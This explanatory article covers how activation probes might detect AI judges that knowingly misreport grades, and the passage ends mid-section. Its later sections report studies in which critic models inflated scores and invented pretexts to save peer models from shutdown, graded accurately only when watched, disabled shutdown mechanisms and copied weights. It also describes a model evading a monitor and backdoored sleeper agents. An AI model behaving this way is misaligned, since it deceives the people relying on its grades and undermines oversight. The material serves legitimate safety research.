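# Using probes to test whether AI judges knowingly report wrong grades

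## How a judge produces a score and how a probe reads its activations

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers now routinely use language models to grade the work of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model used this way is a *judge*. Its grades help developers rank competing systems and select training data for new ones. People who rely on a judge normally see only its *reported score*, which may be a number on a scale or a verdict that one answer is better than another.

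To reach that score, the model computes a long series of intermediate results, lists of numbers called *activations*. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record these activations and fit a *probe*, a simple classifier that tests what information they carry. The question here is whether probes, including those designed as lie detectors, can show that a judge represented a grade as wrong while reporting it. An answer has to distinguish such a case from plain error, bias, and a sound assessment that the output step garbled.

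### From a prompt to a reported score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early systematic study of AI judges, describes the usual formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. The prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics, where a wrong answer can mislead a judge that could solve the problem on its own. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so pairwise comparison of many systems takes many judgments. Single-answer grading scales better but can miss small differences between answers. As a judge, GPT-4, a strong model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

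The score the user sees comes from a probability distribution. At each step, a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked two judges to rate news summaries from 1 to 5. They kept only the logits for the tokens "1" to "5", applied softmax to those five, took the probability-weighted average and rounded it to the nearest whole number.

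Suppose a judge puts probability 0.5 on "5", 0.3 on "4" and 0.2 on "3". The expected score is 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.3, and the reported score is 4.

A different pipeline would have reported a different score from the same distribution. Taking the most likely token gives 5. Drawing a token at random gives 5 50% of the time, 4 30% of the time and 3 20% of the time. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), most earlier work used one of these two methods. A reported score therefore depends partly on a choice made outside the model, which matters for any later claim that a judge "held back" a better grade.

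Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed the weighted average in *G-EVAL* because one digit tends to dominate (often 3 on a five-point scale) and whole-number scores produce many ties. They left the average unrounded, so a summary in their example scores 2.59 for coherence. Alignment researchers also use it on longer scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o grades responses from 0 to 100, and a judge that puts 60% of its probability on "30" and 40% on "40" gives a score of 34.

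Randomly sampling a judge's rating makes it less consistent. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, drew ten ratings per response from each of twelve judges. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale.

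Yes/no verdicts work the same way. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, divide the probability on "yes" tokens by the total probability on "yes" and "no" tokens, so 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no" gives a score of 0.75. This needs only a service that returns token probabilities, but a probe needs the activations, which commercial services do not normally expose.

### Layers and the residual stream

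Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it to that vector. So at any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector into logits for the next token.

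The Gemma 3 judge that Haldar and colleagues studied has 62 layers, and each of its residual-stream vectors holds 5,376 numbers. For comparison, GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Each token position has its own residual stream. Attention, a component of each layer, copies information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at a word halfway through an essay therefore cannot reflect how the essay ends. Only the last token of the prompt can draw on the whole prompt, including the rubric, the question and the full answer. The model also computes the probabilities of "1" to "5" from this position. Haldar and colleagues read the activations there, immediately before the judge outputs a rating. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, the corresponding position is the token just before the score.

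A probe that reads activations only at the end of the prompt may miss a signal that appears only while the judge processes the source article. A shift of one token could also pair an answer with the wrong activation without causing an error. To prevent this, Gulati and Wunder, who record the outputs of individual attention components also at the end of the prompt, made their program stop if the prompt or model version differs from the one that produced the verdict.

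The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe, and no single depth seems right for every task. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) held out part of the training data and chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed best on it. For most of their probes, that layer was somewhere in the middle of the network. For summary grading, Haldar and colleagues found few quality-related signals in the early layers they examined and fitted their probes at layer 53, close to the output.

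### Building a linear probe

A *linear probe* scores an activation vector by how far it points along one learned direction. The simplest way to find the direction is to take a difference of means, which *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced as "mass-mean probing" in work on true and false statements. The recipe has four steps:

1. Run the judge on answers whose correct grades are already known, and record one vector per answer at the chosen layer and token.
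2. Average the vectors for good answers, and separately average those for bad answers.
3. Subtract the bad average from the good one. The result is the direction.
4. Project each new vector onto that direction and compare the result with a threshold.

This example uses invented numbers and two dimensions instead of thousands. Good answers have an average activation of (2, 1) and bad answers an average of (0, −1). The direction is (2, 1) − (0, −1) = (2, 2). Projecting a vector onto it means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. (A strict projection also divides by the direction's length, but that rescales every result equally and changes no decision.) The good average projects to 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 and the bad average to −2. The threshold is 2, the projection of the point midway between the two averages, (1, 0).

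Now the judge grades a new answer and reports 5. The judge's activation is (0.2, −0.6), so the projection is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.8. This is well below 2, so the probe's output is "bad".

One such conflict proves little, because the probe may be wrong about this answer. Researchers therefore compare the probe with the reported score over many answers with known grades. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, use the term *internal-output gap* for the difference between how well the probe and the reported score predict the right grade, and they found sizeable gaps in real judges. Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, used the same four steps to build *defection probes*, which predict from the prompt alone whether a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave.

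The usual alternative to a difference of means is logistic regression, which *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes as a common baseline. It also learns one weight per dimension, plus an offset, but it chooses them to maximize the probability of the training examples' correct labels. This lets it account for how widely the examples scatter, which a difference of means ignores. If the fit in the invented case gave weights of (1, 1) and an offset of −1, the new answer would get 0.2 − 0.6 − 1 = −1.4. The logistic function turns that into a probability of about 0.2 that the answer is good.

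Researchers use simple linear probes instead of stronger classifiers because a powerful classifier could learn to grade the answers itself from whatever the activations preserve of the text. Its success would then be little evidence of what the judge had already worked out. A linear probe is much less able to do this, although its simplicity alone doesn't rule it out.

### Quality probes and honesty probes

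What a probe detects depends mainly on its training labels, and two sorts of label matter for judges.

A *quality probe* is trained on correct grades to estimate what grade the work deserves. Haldar and colleagues, for instance, trained their probes on expert ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on another 320. Such a probe may estimate the grade without picking up the judge's own assessment. Gulati and Wunder point out that a model's judgment and the truth usually agree, so correctness labels cannot show whether a probe tracks actual correctness or what the judge believes.

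An *honesty probe* learns from examples of a model asserting things, some of which it believes are false. It is meant to respond equally to lies on any subject, whether geography or an essay. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built one by asking models which country a famous city is in, with instructions either to be honest or to lie. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked the model whether it had lied, and trained the classifier on activations at its yes/no reply. Other honesty probes learn from true and false statements, or from role-played characters with a reason to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues compared several honesty probes and found that they differ more in training data than in the mathematics of the classifier, which is usually logistic regression.

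Suppose a judge gives a 5 to a polished but flawed proof. If nothing in the judge's assessment registers the flaw as a reason for a low grade, the 5 is a sincere mistake, and an honesty probe should not flag it. A quality probe might still read "bad", because the activations can contain traces of the flaw that played no part in the assessment. If the judge does represent the proof as deserving a low grade and reports 5 anyway, a good honesty probe should flag the score. A quality probe can run before the judge has output anything, while an honesty probe generally needs an assertion, which here means the score itself or the reply to a follow-up question.

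### Measuring how well a detector works

A probe outputs a number. Several metrics summarise how well that number separates the cases of interest, such as dishonest grades, from the rest, and they can give quite different impressions of the same probe.

*AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives two dishonest grades, the positive cases, scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives three honest grades scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The dishonest grade scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one dishonest and one honest grade, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means the detector ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 means it does no better than guessing, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

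AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but less useful for deciding whether to deploy one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of errors, AUROC amounts to an average over every possible review budget (the share of answers that people check), so performance at an 80% budget counts as much as performance at 5%. In one of their comparisons, two scores had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget.

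The *true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate* measures a detector at a single threshold. An auditor first decides what false-positive rate is tolerable, often 1%, and sets the threshold to match. With 1,000 honest grades and 50 dishonest ones, a threshold that flags 10 of the honest grades has a false-positive rate of 1%. If it also flags 30 of the dishonest ones, the true-positive rate is 60%. The strict limit matters because dishonest grades may be rare. If only 10 of 100,000 grades are dishonest, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching about six dishonest grades.

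*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of positives that a detector flags and the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged. A detector that flags 90% of dishonest grades and leaves 70% of honest ones unflagged scores 80%. Ordinary accuracy would mislead here. If 990 grades out of 1,000 are honest, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

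Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which auditors often have to set on different material from what they want to check. Cooney and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of a model's replies to ordinary instructions, then applied it to lies. If the probe's scores are lower overall on the new material, it can rank every dishonest grade above every honest one, for an AUROC of 1, and still flag none of the dishonest grades.

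## What it means for a judge to misgrade knowingly

To compute metrics such as AUROC, someone must first sort the grades into honest and dishonest ones. This is the hard part with judges, because anyone who knows the right grade can spot a wrong one, but the same wrong grade can come from different processes, only some of which involve the judge knowing that the grade is wrong.

A judge *knowingly misgrades* when it reports a grade that it internally represents as wrong at the time. For example, a judge might review a Python function meant to return the largest number in a list. The function starts its running maximum at 0, so it works on most lists but returns 0 for a list containing only −3 and −7. The rubric reserves 5 for code that is correct on every valid input, but the judge reports 5/5.

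### Six explanations for one wrong score

The judge may have missed the bug, or it may have been swayed by presentation, such as tidy variable names or a long, confident explanation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls for judges that verify the reasoning attached to an answer instead of being persuaded by it. The high ratings that Girrbach and colleagues observed also arose because most responses look strong when there is no reference answer to compare them with.

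The judge may also have registered the bug without the score reflecting it. Its activations might encode that the maximum starts at 0, while the computation that produces the score doesn't use that information. Or training may have taught the judge to automatically pass a certain kind of code, such as anything with a particular comment at the top.

In the two remaining cases, the judge takes the code to be wrong but still reports 5. It may have no further aim, for instance if it is only following an instruction in the prompt, or it may be trying to cause a result, such as getting the code merged.

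| Why the judge reported 5/5 | Knowing? | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the bug | No | No |
| Length or polish swayed it | No | No |
| It registered the bug, but the score doesn't reflect it | Only if it also represented the 5 as wrong | No |
| It has a reflex to pass this kind of code | Not on this evidence alone | No |
| It took the code to be wrong and said otherwise | Yes | Not necessarily |
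| It did so to cause a result | Yes | Yes |

The judge's written explanation is a poor guide to which row applies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators read judges' rationales for wrong verdicts and tried to infer each verdict. They recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. A judge that missed the bug will usually write a coherent defence of its 5, and so could a judge that is hiding the bug.

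### Defining a knowing falsehood

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition available. It focuses on detecting *knowing falsehoods* to avoid the philosophical uncertainty around deception, which usually involves intent. The paper defines knowing falsehoods with two conditions. The model's final response, r, must assert at least one statement s that has a truth value, and the model must believe that s is false given the context C, which is everything before r. The second condition is written as Bel(¬s | C), where ¬s means "not s".

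Under the strict rubric, a judge that gives a 5 asserts that the function is correct on every valid input. The judge misgrades knowingly if it gives a 5 while believing, given everything in its context, that the function is wrong on at least one valid input.

The definition doesn't require s to actually be false. If a judge mistakenly believed a correct function was broken and still gave it 5, it would be stating a knowing falsehood, even though the grade is right. Comparing its scores with correct grades would never reveal this. The definition also excludes misleading truths. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. A judge could do the same by reporting an accurate score and adding a comment that steers the reader away from the bug.

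Sampling can also produce a wrong grade that the judge did not favor. Suppose the judge puts probability 0.8 on "2" and 0.05 on "5", and the pipeline happens to draw the "5". Read literally, the definition might count this as a knowing falsehood. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an output as the model's preference when the model's own scores favored the truthful answer. This reasoning seems right for judges too. An accidental "5" is an error in the pipeline, and to rule out such an error, an auditor needs the judge's probabilities as well as its reported score.

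### Three grounds for saying what a judge believed

Belief is the difficult term in the definition. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a belief to a model when any one of three conditions holds.

**Evidence in the context.** A judge can be said to know that a statement is true if its context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output. Here the prompt might include a test log showing that the function returned 0 for −3 and −7. A judge that still reports a grade of 5 has contradicted that evidence. But a judge can overlook one line in a long log, and this criterion would then count the mistake as a lie.

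In **neutral elicitation**, the researcher starts with a context containing some pressure that, given the model's training, is likely to change its answer. The researcher makes the smallest edit that removes the pressure, checks that no other incentive remains, and records the model's new answer. For example, if the prompt warns that the programmer will lose their job for any score below 4, the researcher deletes the warning. If the judge then reports 2 almost every time, it presumably believed all along that the code deserved a 2.

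In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten neutral runs. Grades are less stable than these answers. If a judge gives a piece of work its most common rating 80% of the time, and the runs are independent, all ten runs will give that rating only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). A researcher would have to discard many cases or accept a looser standard for what counts as the judge's belief. A statement that puts pressure on the judge can also be evidence about the work. "A senior engineer has already approved this code" pushes the judge toward a high score, but it is also a reason to think that the code works.

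A statement is a **belief instilled by training** if the model predicts some training corpus well and could not do so without internalizing the statement. The belief may come from the developer's original training or from a researcher's later fine-tuning. This definition suits facts better than grades. Any capable model has learned that −3 is greater than −7, but it may not have noticed what a particular function does with those numbers. A researcher could bring the definition closer to grading by fine-tuning the judge on documents about an invented code library with a known defect, then asking it to grade code that relies on the defective part. The researcher would still have to check that the judge had acquired the belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that most existing models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

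If the first ground applies, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the falsehood *contextual*, because the transcript alone settles the matter. All other knowing falsehoods are *introspective*, and labeling them takes knowledge of the particular model. (Where training instilled a fact so well known that the choice of model hardly matters, they use the term "pseudo-contextual".)

A probe could be more useful for introspective misgrades than for contextual ones, which a second model or a careful reader with the test log can catch. Introspective misgrades can't be identified from the text alone, since two judges might give the same 5 with the same comment even though one missed the bug and the other saw it. However, contextual examples are much easier to collect because their labels hold for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes on contextual falsehoods and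 found that they often worked on introspective ones too.

### Whether a score on a vague rubric can be false

A judge that gives code a 5 for correctness makes a definite claim, but it is less clear what a judge claims by giving a response a 4 for "helpfulness". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that OpenAI uses to grade political bias, which includes terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that mean different things in different traditions. Even with a detailed rubric, the judge has to settle borderline cases itself. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which don't give enough information to fix one interpretation, from vague ones, which don't specify where to draw the line. Either problem can leave an item with more than one correct response.

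*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, suggests a way to handle this. It contrasts forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, with response-set ratings, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable. In a forced choice, a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can report only one of them.

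A score on a vague rubric can be read as a modest claim that the reported rating is one of the reasonable ones. On this reading, if a judge would accept either 3 or 4 for an essay when asked neutrally, reporting 4 isn't a lie, even if the judge leans toward 3, but reporting 1 is. Such scores can be false only when they fall outside the range the judge finds acceptable. A judge could still bias a whole ranking without a single knowing falsehood by always giving one developer's model the top of that range and its competitors the bottom.

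### From reflex to strategy

A detector built to find scheming judges should be tested on judges that scheme, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack clear examples. They borrow a scale from work on animals:

- **Passive deception** involves no action. A stick insect's body fools predators whatever the insect does. A judge that scores nearly everything 5 would likewise mislead anyone who takes a 5 to be exceptional.
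- **Conditioned deception** responds to a cue. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime in the garden. A judge that passes any code with a certain comment belongs here.
- **Tactical deception** happens because of its expected effect on someone's mind, as when a poker player bluffs. A judge at this level would pass the code because the reader will then believe that it works.

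Only the last level is strategic in the sense that worries Smith and colleagues. The middle level is the hardest to classify as knowing or not. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might know that its answer is false, or it might have learned to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right.

Smith and colleagues discuss one case in which the model is itself a kind of judge. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the loan decisions. The training data rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal the bias or a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex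 is more likely in such a narrow setting.

Telling the two apart requires counterfactual tests. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests conditioning. Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for a simulated trader that may have used an insider tip. The trader could falsely deny a trade, which would protect its gains, or falsely confess to one, which would protect nothing. If the model favors only the false denial, that is some evidence that the advantage is driving it.

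A researcher could vary whether a high score from the judge achieves anything. One version of the prompt might say that a score of 4 or more merges the code automatically, and another that the score will go unused. A third could say that the user has already seen the function fail on negative numbers, so a 5 wouldn't fool anyone. A judge that inflates scores strategically should stop when inflation is pointless, while one that inflates by reflex would probably continue. Even a positive result wouldn't show where the judge's aim came from. If the prompt supplied it, the experiment would show that the judge can pursue such an aim, but would give little evidence about whether it would adopt one unprompted.

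### Role-play and changed beliefs

Models rarely lie spontaneously in experiments, so researchers often put them in a story. Smith and colleagues describe a benchmark prompt that casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, with the President asking about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. The reply would count as dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but it reads more like fiction, and an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. A prompt that casts a judge as a reviewer at a desperate startup raises the same doubt, since the 5 may be the grade a character would give rather than the model's own.

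Sometimes a prompt changes what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest error.

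The same problem arises with AI judges, because a line meant to pressure a judge can instead change what it believes about the work. For example, a judge may be grading a function that fails on negative numbers. If the prompt says that the input list holds distances and never contains negative numbers, the judge has good reason to call the function correct. A score of 5 is then sincere, even if the judge gives a 2 without that line. A researcher who added the line as pressure would wrongly record the 5 as a lie.

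Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any statement that contradicts the model's "default belief", even if it fits a character the model is playing. They measure this belief by sampling five answers from the model as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They count role-play as lying because the user receives the same false content either way. This rule produces usable labels and suits a judge whose users expect the assistant's own assessment, but it doesn't settle whether the model still holds its default belief while playing a role.

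Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to test whether models believe what they say in character. They gave models historical personas such as Darwin and measured how the probes scored claims that the persona would have accepted but that are now known to be false, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character made it adopt the persona almost every time, but raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the model said far more than how it represented the facts. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be tracking something other than belief. Still, their results suggest that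 playing a lenient reviewer probably changes a judge's view of the code only slightly, whereas some kinds of training could change it more.

### Doubts about reading beliefs from activations

The idea of finding out what a model "knows" but doesn't report owes much to the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture still looks fine, but the AI must have represented the tampering to predict the picture. The paper proposes training a "reporter" to answer questions from the AI's internal computation. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which states what the AI has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which states what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two would do equally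 well in training and give different answers only where people are fooled.

A quality probe has the same weakness. If the experts who supplied its training grades tended to overlook negative numbers, the probe could learn to predict those experts' grades. It would then rate the buggy function "good" even if the judge had clearly recognized the bug.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a cruder failure in practice. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were about 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. Inserting "not" into these statements cut accuracy to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some other negated statements to the training set raised it only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth in the training data. Many properties could do this,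 such as being both true and commonly believed. Researchers can't rule them all out, because they can train only on statements whose truth they are sure of.

A probe that passed every such test might still not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a person who forecasts stock prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them; his beliefs are the ones he uses when he buys stocks. Similarly, a quality probe could extract the right grade from a judge that never used that information.

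Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that models have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict the next word, just as it helped animals that evolution selected only for reproduction. This is their reply to skeptics who say that a system built to predict words can't be concerned with truth. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that models represent the world. They respond to similar challenges, including the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do.

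In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards, each a matter of degree. For a judge they would come to roughly this:

- **Accuracy**: the representation is right about code whose bugs are obvious.
- **Coherence**: "this code has a bug" and "this code has no bug" get opposite readings, and rephrasing them changes nothing.
- **Uniformity**: the same method of reading it works for essays and proofs.
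- **Use**: the judge relies on it in deciding what to output.

It is hard to show that a lying judge uses its belief about the code, because its score doesn't follow that belief, so the evidence has to come from the judge's other behavior. For example, a researcher might edit the representation of the belief and see whether the judge still repairs the right line when asked to fix the code. Herrmann and Levinstein note that someone who wants to deceive does better with true beliefs, so a knowing misgrader should be using its assessment somewhere.

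Another reply to the skeptics relies on models' behavior rather than their activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about each case through 16 prompts, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For highly capable models, it ranked 80–95% of outcomes correctly across medical screening, a social deduction game and forecasts of social science experiments. Weaker models' answers were much less coherent.

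The same approach could work for a judge. If its bets, bug reports and merge decisions all implied that the function was broken, and only its score implied otherwise, that would be strong evidence that it misgraded knowingly. But Smith and colleagues point out that a model keeping up a lie may give false answers to follow-up questions too. A judge that did this would look like one that had sincerely missed the bug.

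### A judge told to be lenient

Suppose the prompt tells the judge to be encouraging and to ignore rare inputs, and the judge reports 5, but it reports 2 without that instruction. The 5 is not a lie, because the instruction changed what a 5 means. Under the lenient standard, a 5 means only that the function works on ordinary lists, which the judge believes. Applying neutral elicitation mechanically, by comparing the two numbers, would wrongly label the 5 a lie. The question should instead be whether the function meets the standard that applies.

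If the prompt instead instructs the judge to give a 5 whatever it finds, while users still see the strict rubric, a 5 means to them that the code is correct on every valid input. A judge that understands this and has seen the bug is misgrading knowingly, though not strategically, since it is only following an order. Adding "Be generous" to the strict rubric creates a case between these two. Whether the judge is misgrading knowingly then depends on which standard it believed it was applying, which also has to be established.

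### A judge that talks itself into the wrong grade

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. This one might note that the maximum starts at 0, argue that nobody would pass a list of negative numbers, and then call the code correct. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) call this kind of reasoning toward a desired conclusion motivated reasoning. They observe that the written trace can record it faithfully and still mislead a reader.

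Whether the 5 is a knowing falsehood depends on what the judge believes when it reports the score, because Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition treats reasoning as part of the context. The 5 is sincere if the argument changed the judge's assessment, however bad the argument, but it is a lie if the judge still believed the function was broken and wrote the argument as a pretext. The text may be identical in both cases. The early remark about the bug doesn't show which case applies, because the judge may have since explained the bug away.

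Smolin and Wilder branched a model after it had started reasoning, elicited its beliefs separately in each branch, and found that models' beliefs do shift over the course of reasoning. A researcher could branch the judge before and after the argument about negative numbers, and ask each branch whether the function works. Asking only at the end is riskier because the question itself changes the model's state, so the answer may not reflect an earlier state, an error that Shkolnikov calls "deferred commitment". A run without reasoning doesn't reveal what the judge "really" thought either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning generally made judges worse on easy comparisons and had mixed effects on hard ones.

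A probe that reads the activations just before the judge gives its score avoids the extra question. A low reading taken earlier might show only that the judge had doubts that it later dropped. If training had taught a judge to talk itself into dismissing every bug it noticed, it could routinely misgrade code without lying, and an honesty probe would have no lie to detect.

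## Recorded cases of models shading grades on purpose

In 2026, two research groups recorded capable models inflating grades or giving false labels, though neither group had trained them to. In both experiments, the judge learned that an accurate verdict would have a consequence it might object to, such as another model being shut down. Most of the evidence that a judge knew its verdict was wrong comes from what it wrote while reasoning.

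### Grading a colleague that a low score would shut down

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT 5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Each model acted as a "critic" at a fictional company and dealt with a second AI agent, its peer. The critic had no instructions to protect the peer and learned only how well the two had worked together before.

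Two of the scenarios are grading tasks:

- **A financial report.** The critic summarizes a year of the peer's financial data and gives a grade from A to C under company guidelines. The data show steady net losses, which call for a C, and a C triggers the peer's shutdown.
- **Scoring 20 outputs.** The critic marks 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the company retires the peer if it scores below a threshold. Potter and colleagues chose outputs that should fail. One set covers mathematics, science and other facts, another covers word associations, and a third uses harmless stand-ins for harmful content.

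The right grade is clearest for the financial report and the factual outputs, because passing them contradicts evidence in the critic's own context. A critic could more easily disagree sincerely about the right grade for word associations.

The critic's records also included a trust score for the peer, which was 9.5 out of 10 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. Potter and colleagues found that models protected even uncooperative peers, and protected cooperative ones more. Random error doesn't easily explain this pattern, but a halo effect could explain part of it, since a critic that has found a peer reliable may expect its work to be good.

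Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. These are the most widely quoted rates, but they don't measure grading. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, describes GPT 5.2's misrepresentation, a category that includes inflated scores, as consistent but moderate.

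The researchers gave the critics a scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash used the scratchpad to weigh accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. This looks a lot like knowing misgrading, because the model chose marks for their effect on the total. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

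Another scenario repeats the scoring task with and without monitoring. Some critics graded accurately when they expected humans to be watching and inflated the scores when they didn't. A critic that does this can evidently work out the right score, so its unmonitored scores are unlikely to be simple mistakes. However, the monitored version also threatened the critic with retraining or replacement, which may have made it more careful.

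A replication later in 2026 covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It tested only the behaviors for which the original study had found statistically significant effects. In most scenarios, critics again favored their peers, and favored well-liked peers more. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures. Gemini 3 Flash deviated most, by more than 20 points. The original team had also got different numbers when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with nothing changed on its side, so Google may have altered the model behind the service. Fifty runs were enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

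The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, critics protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty to other AIs is probably not the explanation. A general reluctance to cause harm through a grade fits better and would produce the same false grades.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics suspect the models recognized a simulation and that the results mostly reflect the experiment's design. Potter replied that the team had never argued that the models had a genuine motive to preserve peers. A judge can knowingly misgrade without such a motive. But if the grading model took the whole scenario for fiction, it may have given the inflated grade as a character it was playing.

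The replication's analysis of reasoning traces gives more direct evidence of awareness. A language model sorted traces from Kimi K2.5 and the newer Kimi K3 by whether they mentioned a conflict with the instructions. Among the Kimi K2.5 runs that went wrong, 99% of the traces mentioned the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. But this analysis grew out of an experiment on copying weights, and its published examples come from those file-transfer scenarios rather than from grading. Knowing that the instructions forbid copying a file is different from believing that a grade is wrong, so the 99% shouldn't be read as how often models knowingly misgrade.

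### Mislabeling transcripts to protect a refusal

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test, because the task is a single judgment with a nearly mechanical right answer. The judge reads a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction from its operator (the business deploying it), then labels the transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant" according to whether the model followed its operator's instructions. In 10 of the 18 transcripts, the operator wants help with experiments designed to distress AI models, and in the other eight, with a system for surveilling citizens or classifying them politically.

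It didn't, so the right label is "non-compliant". The researchers labeled the transcripts by hand, and judges based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them.

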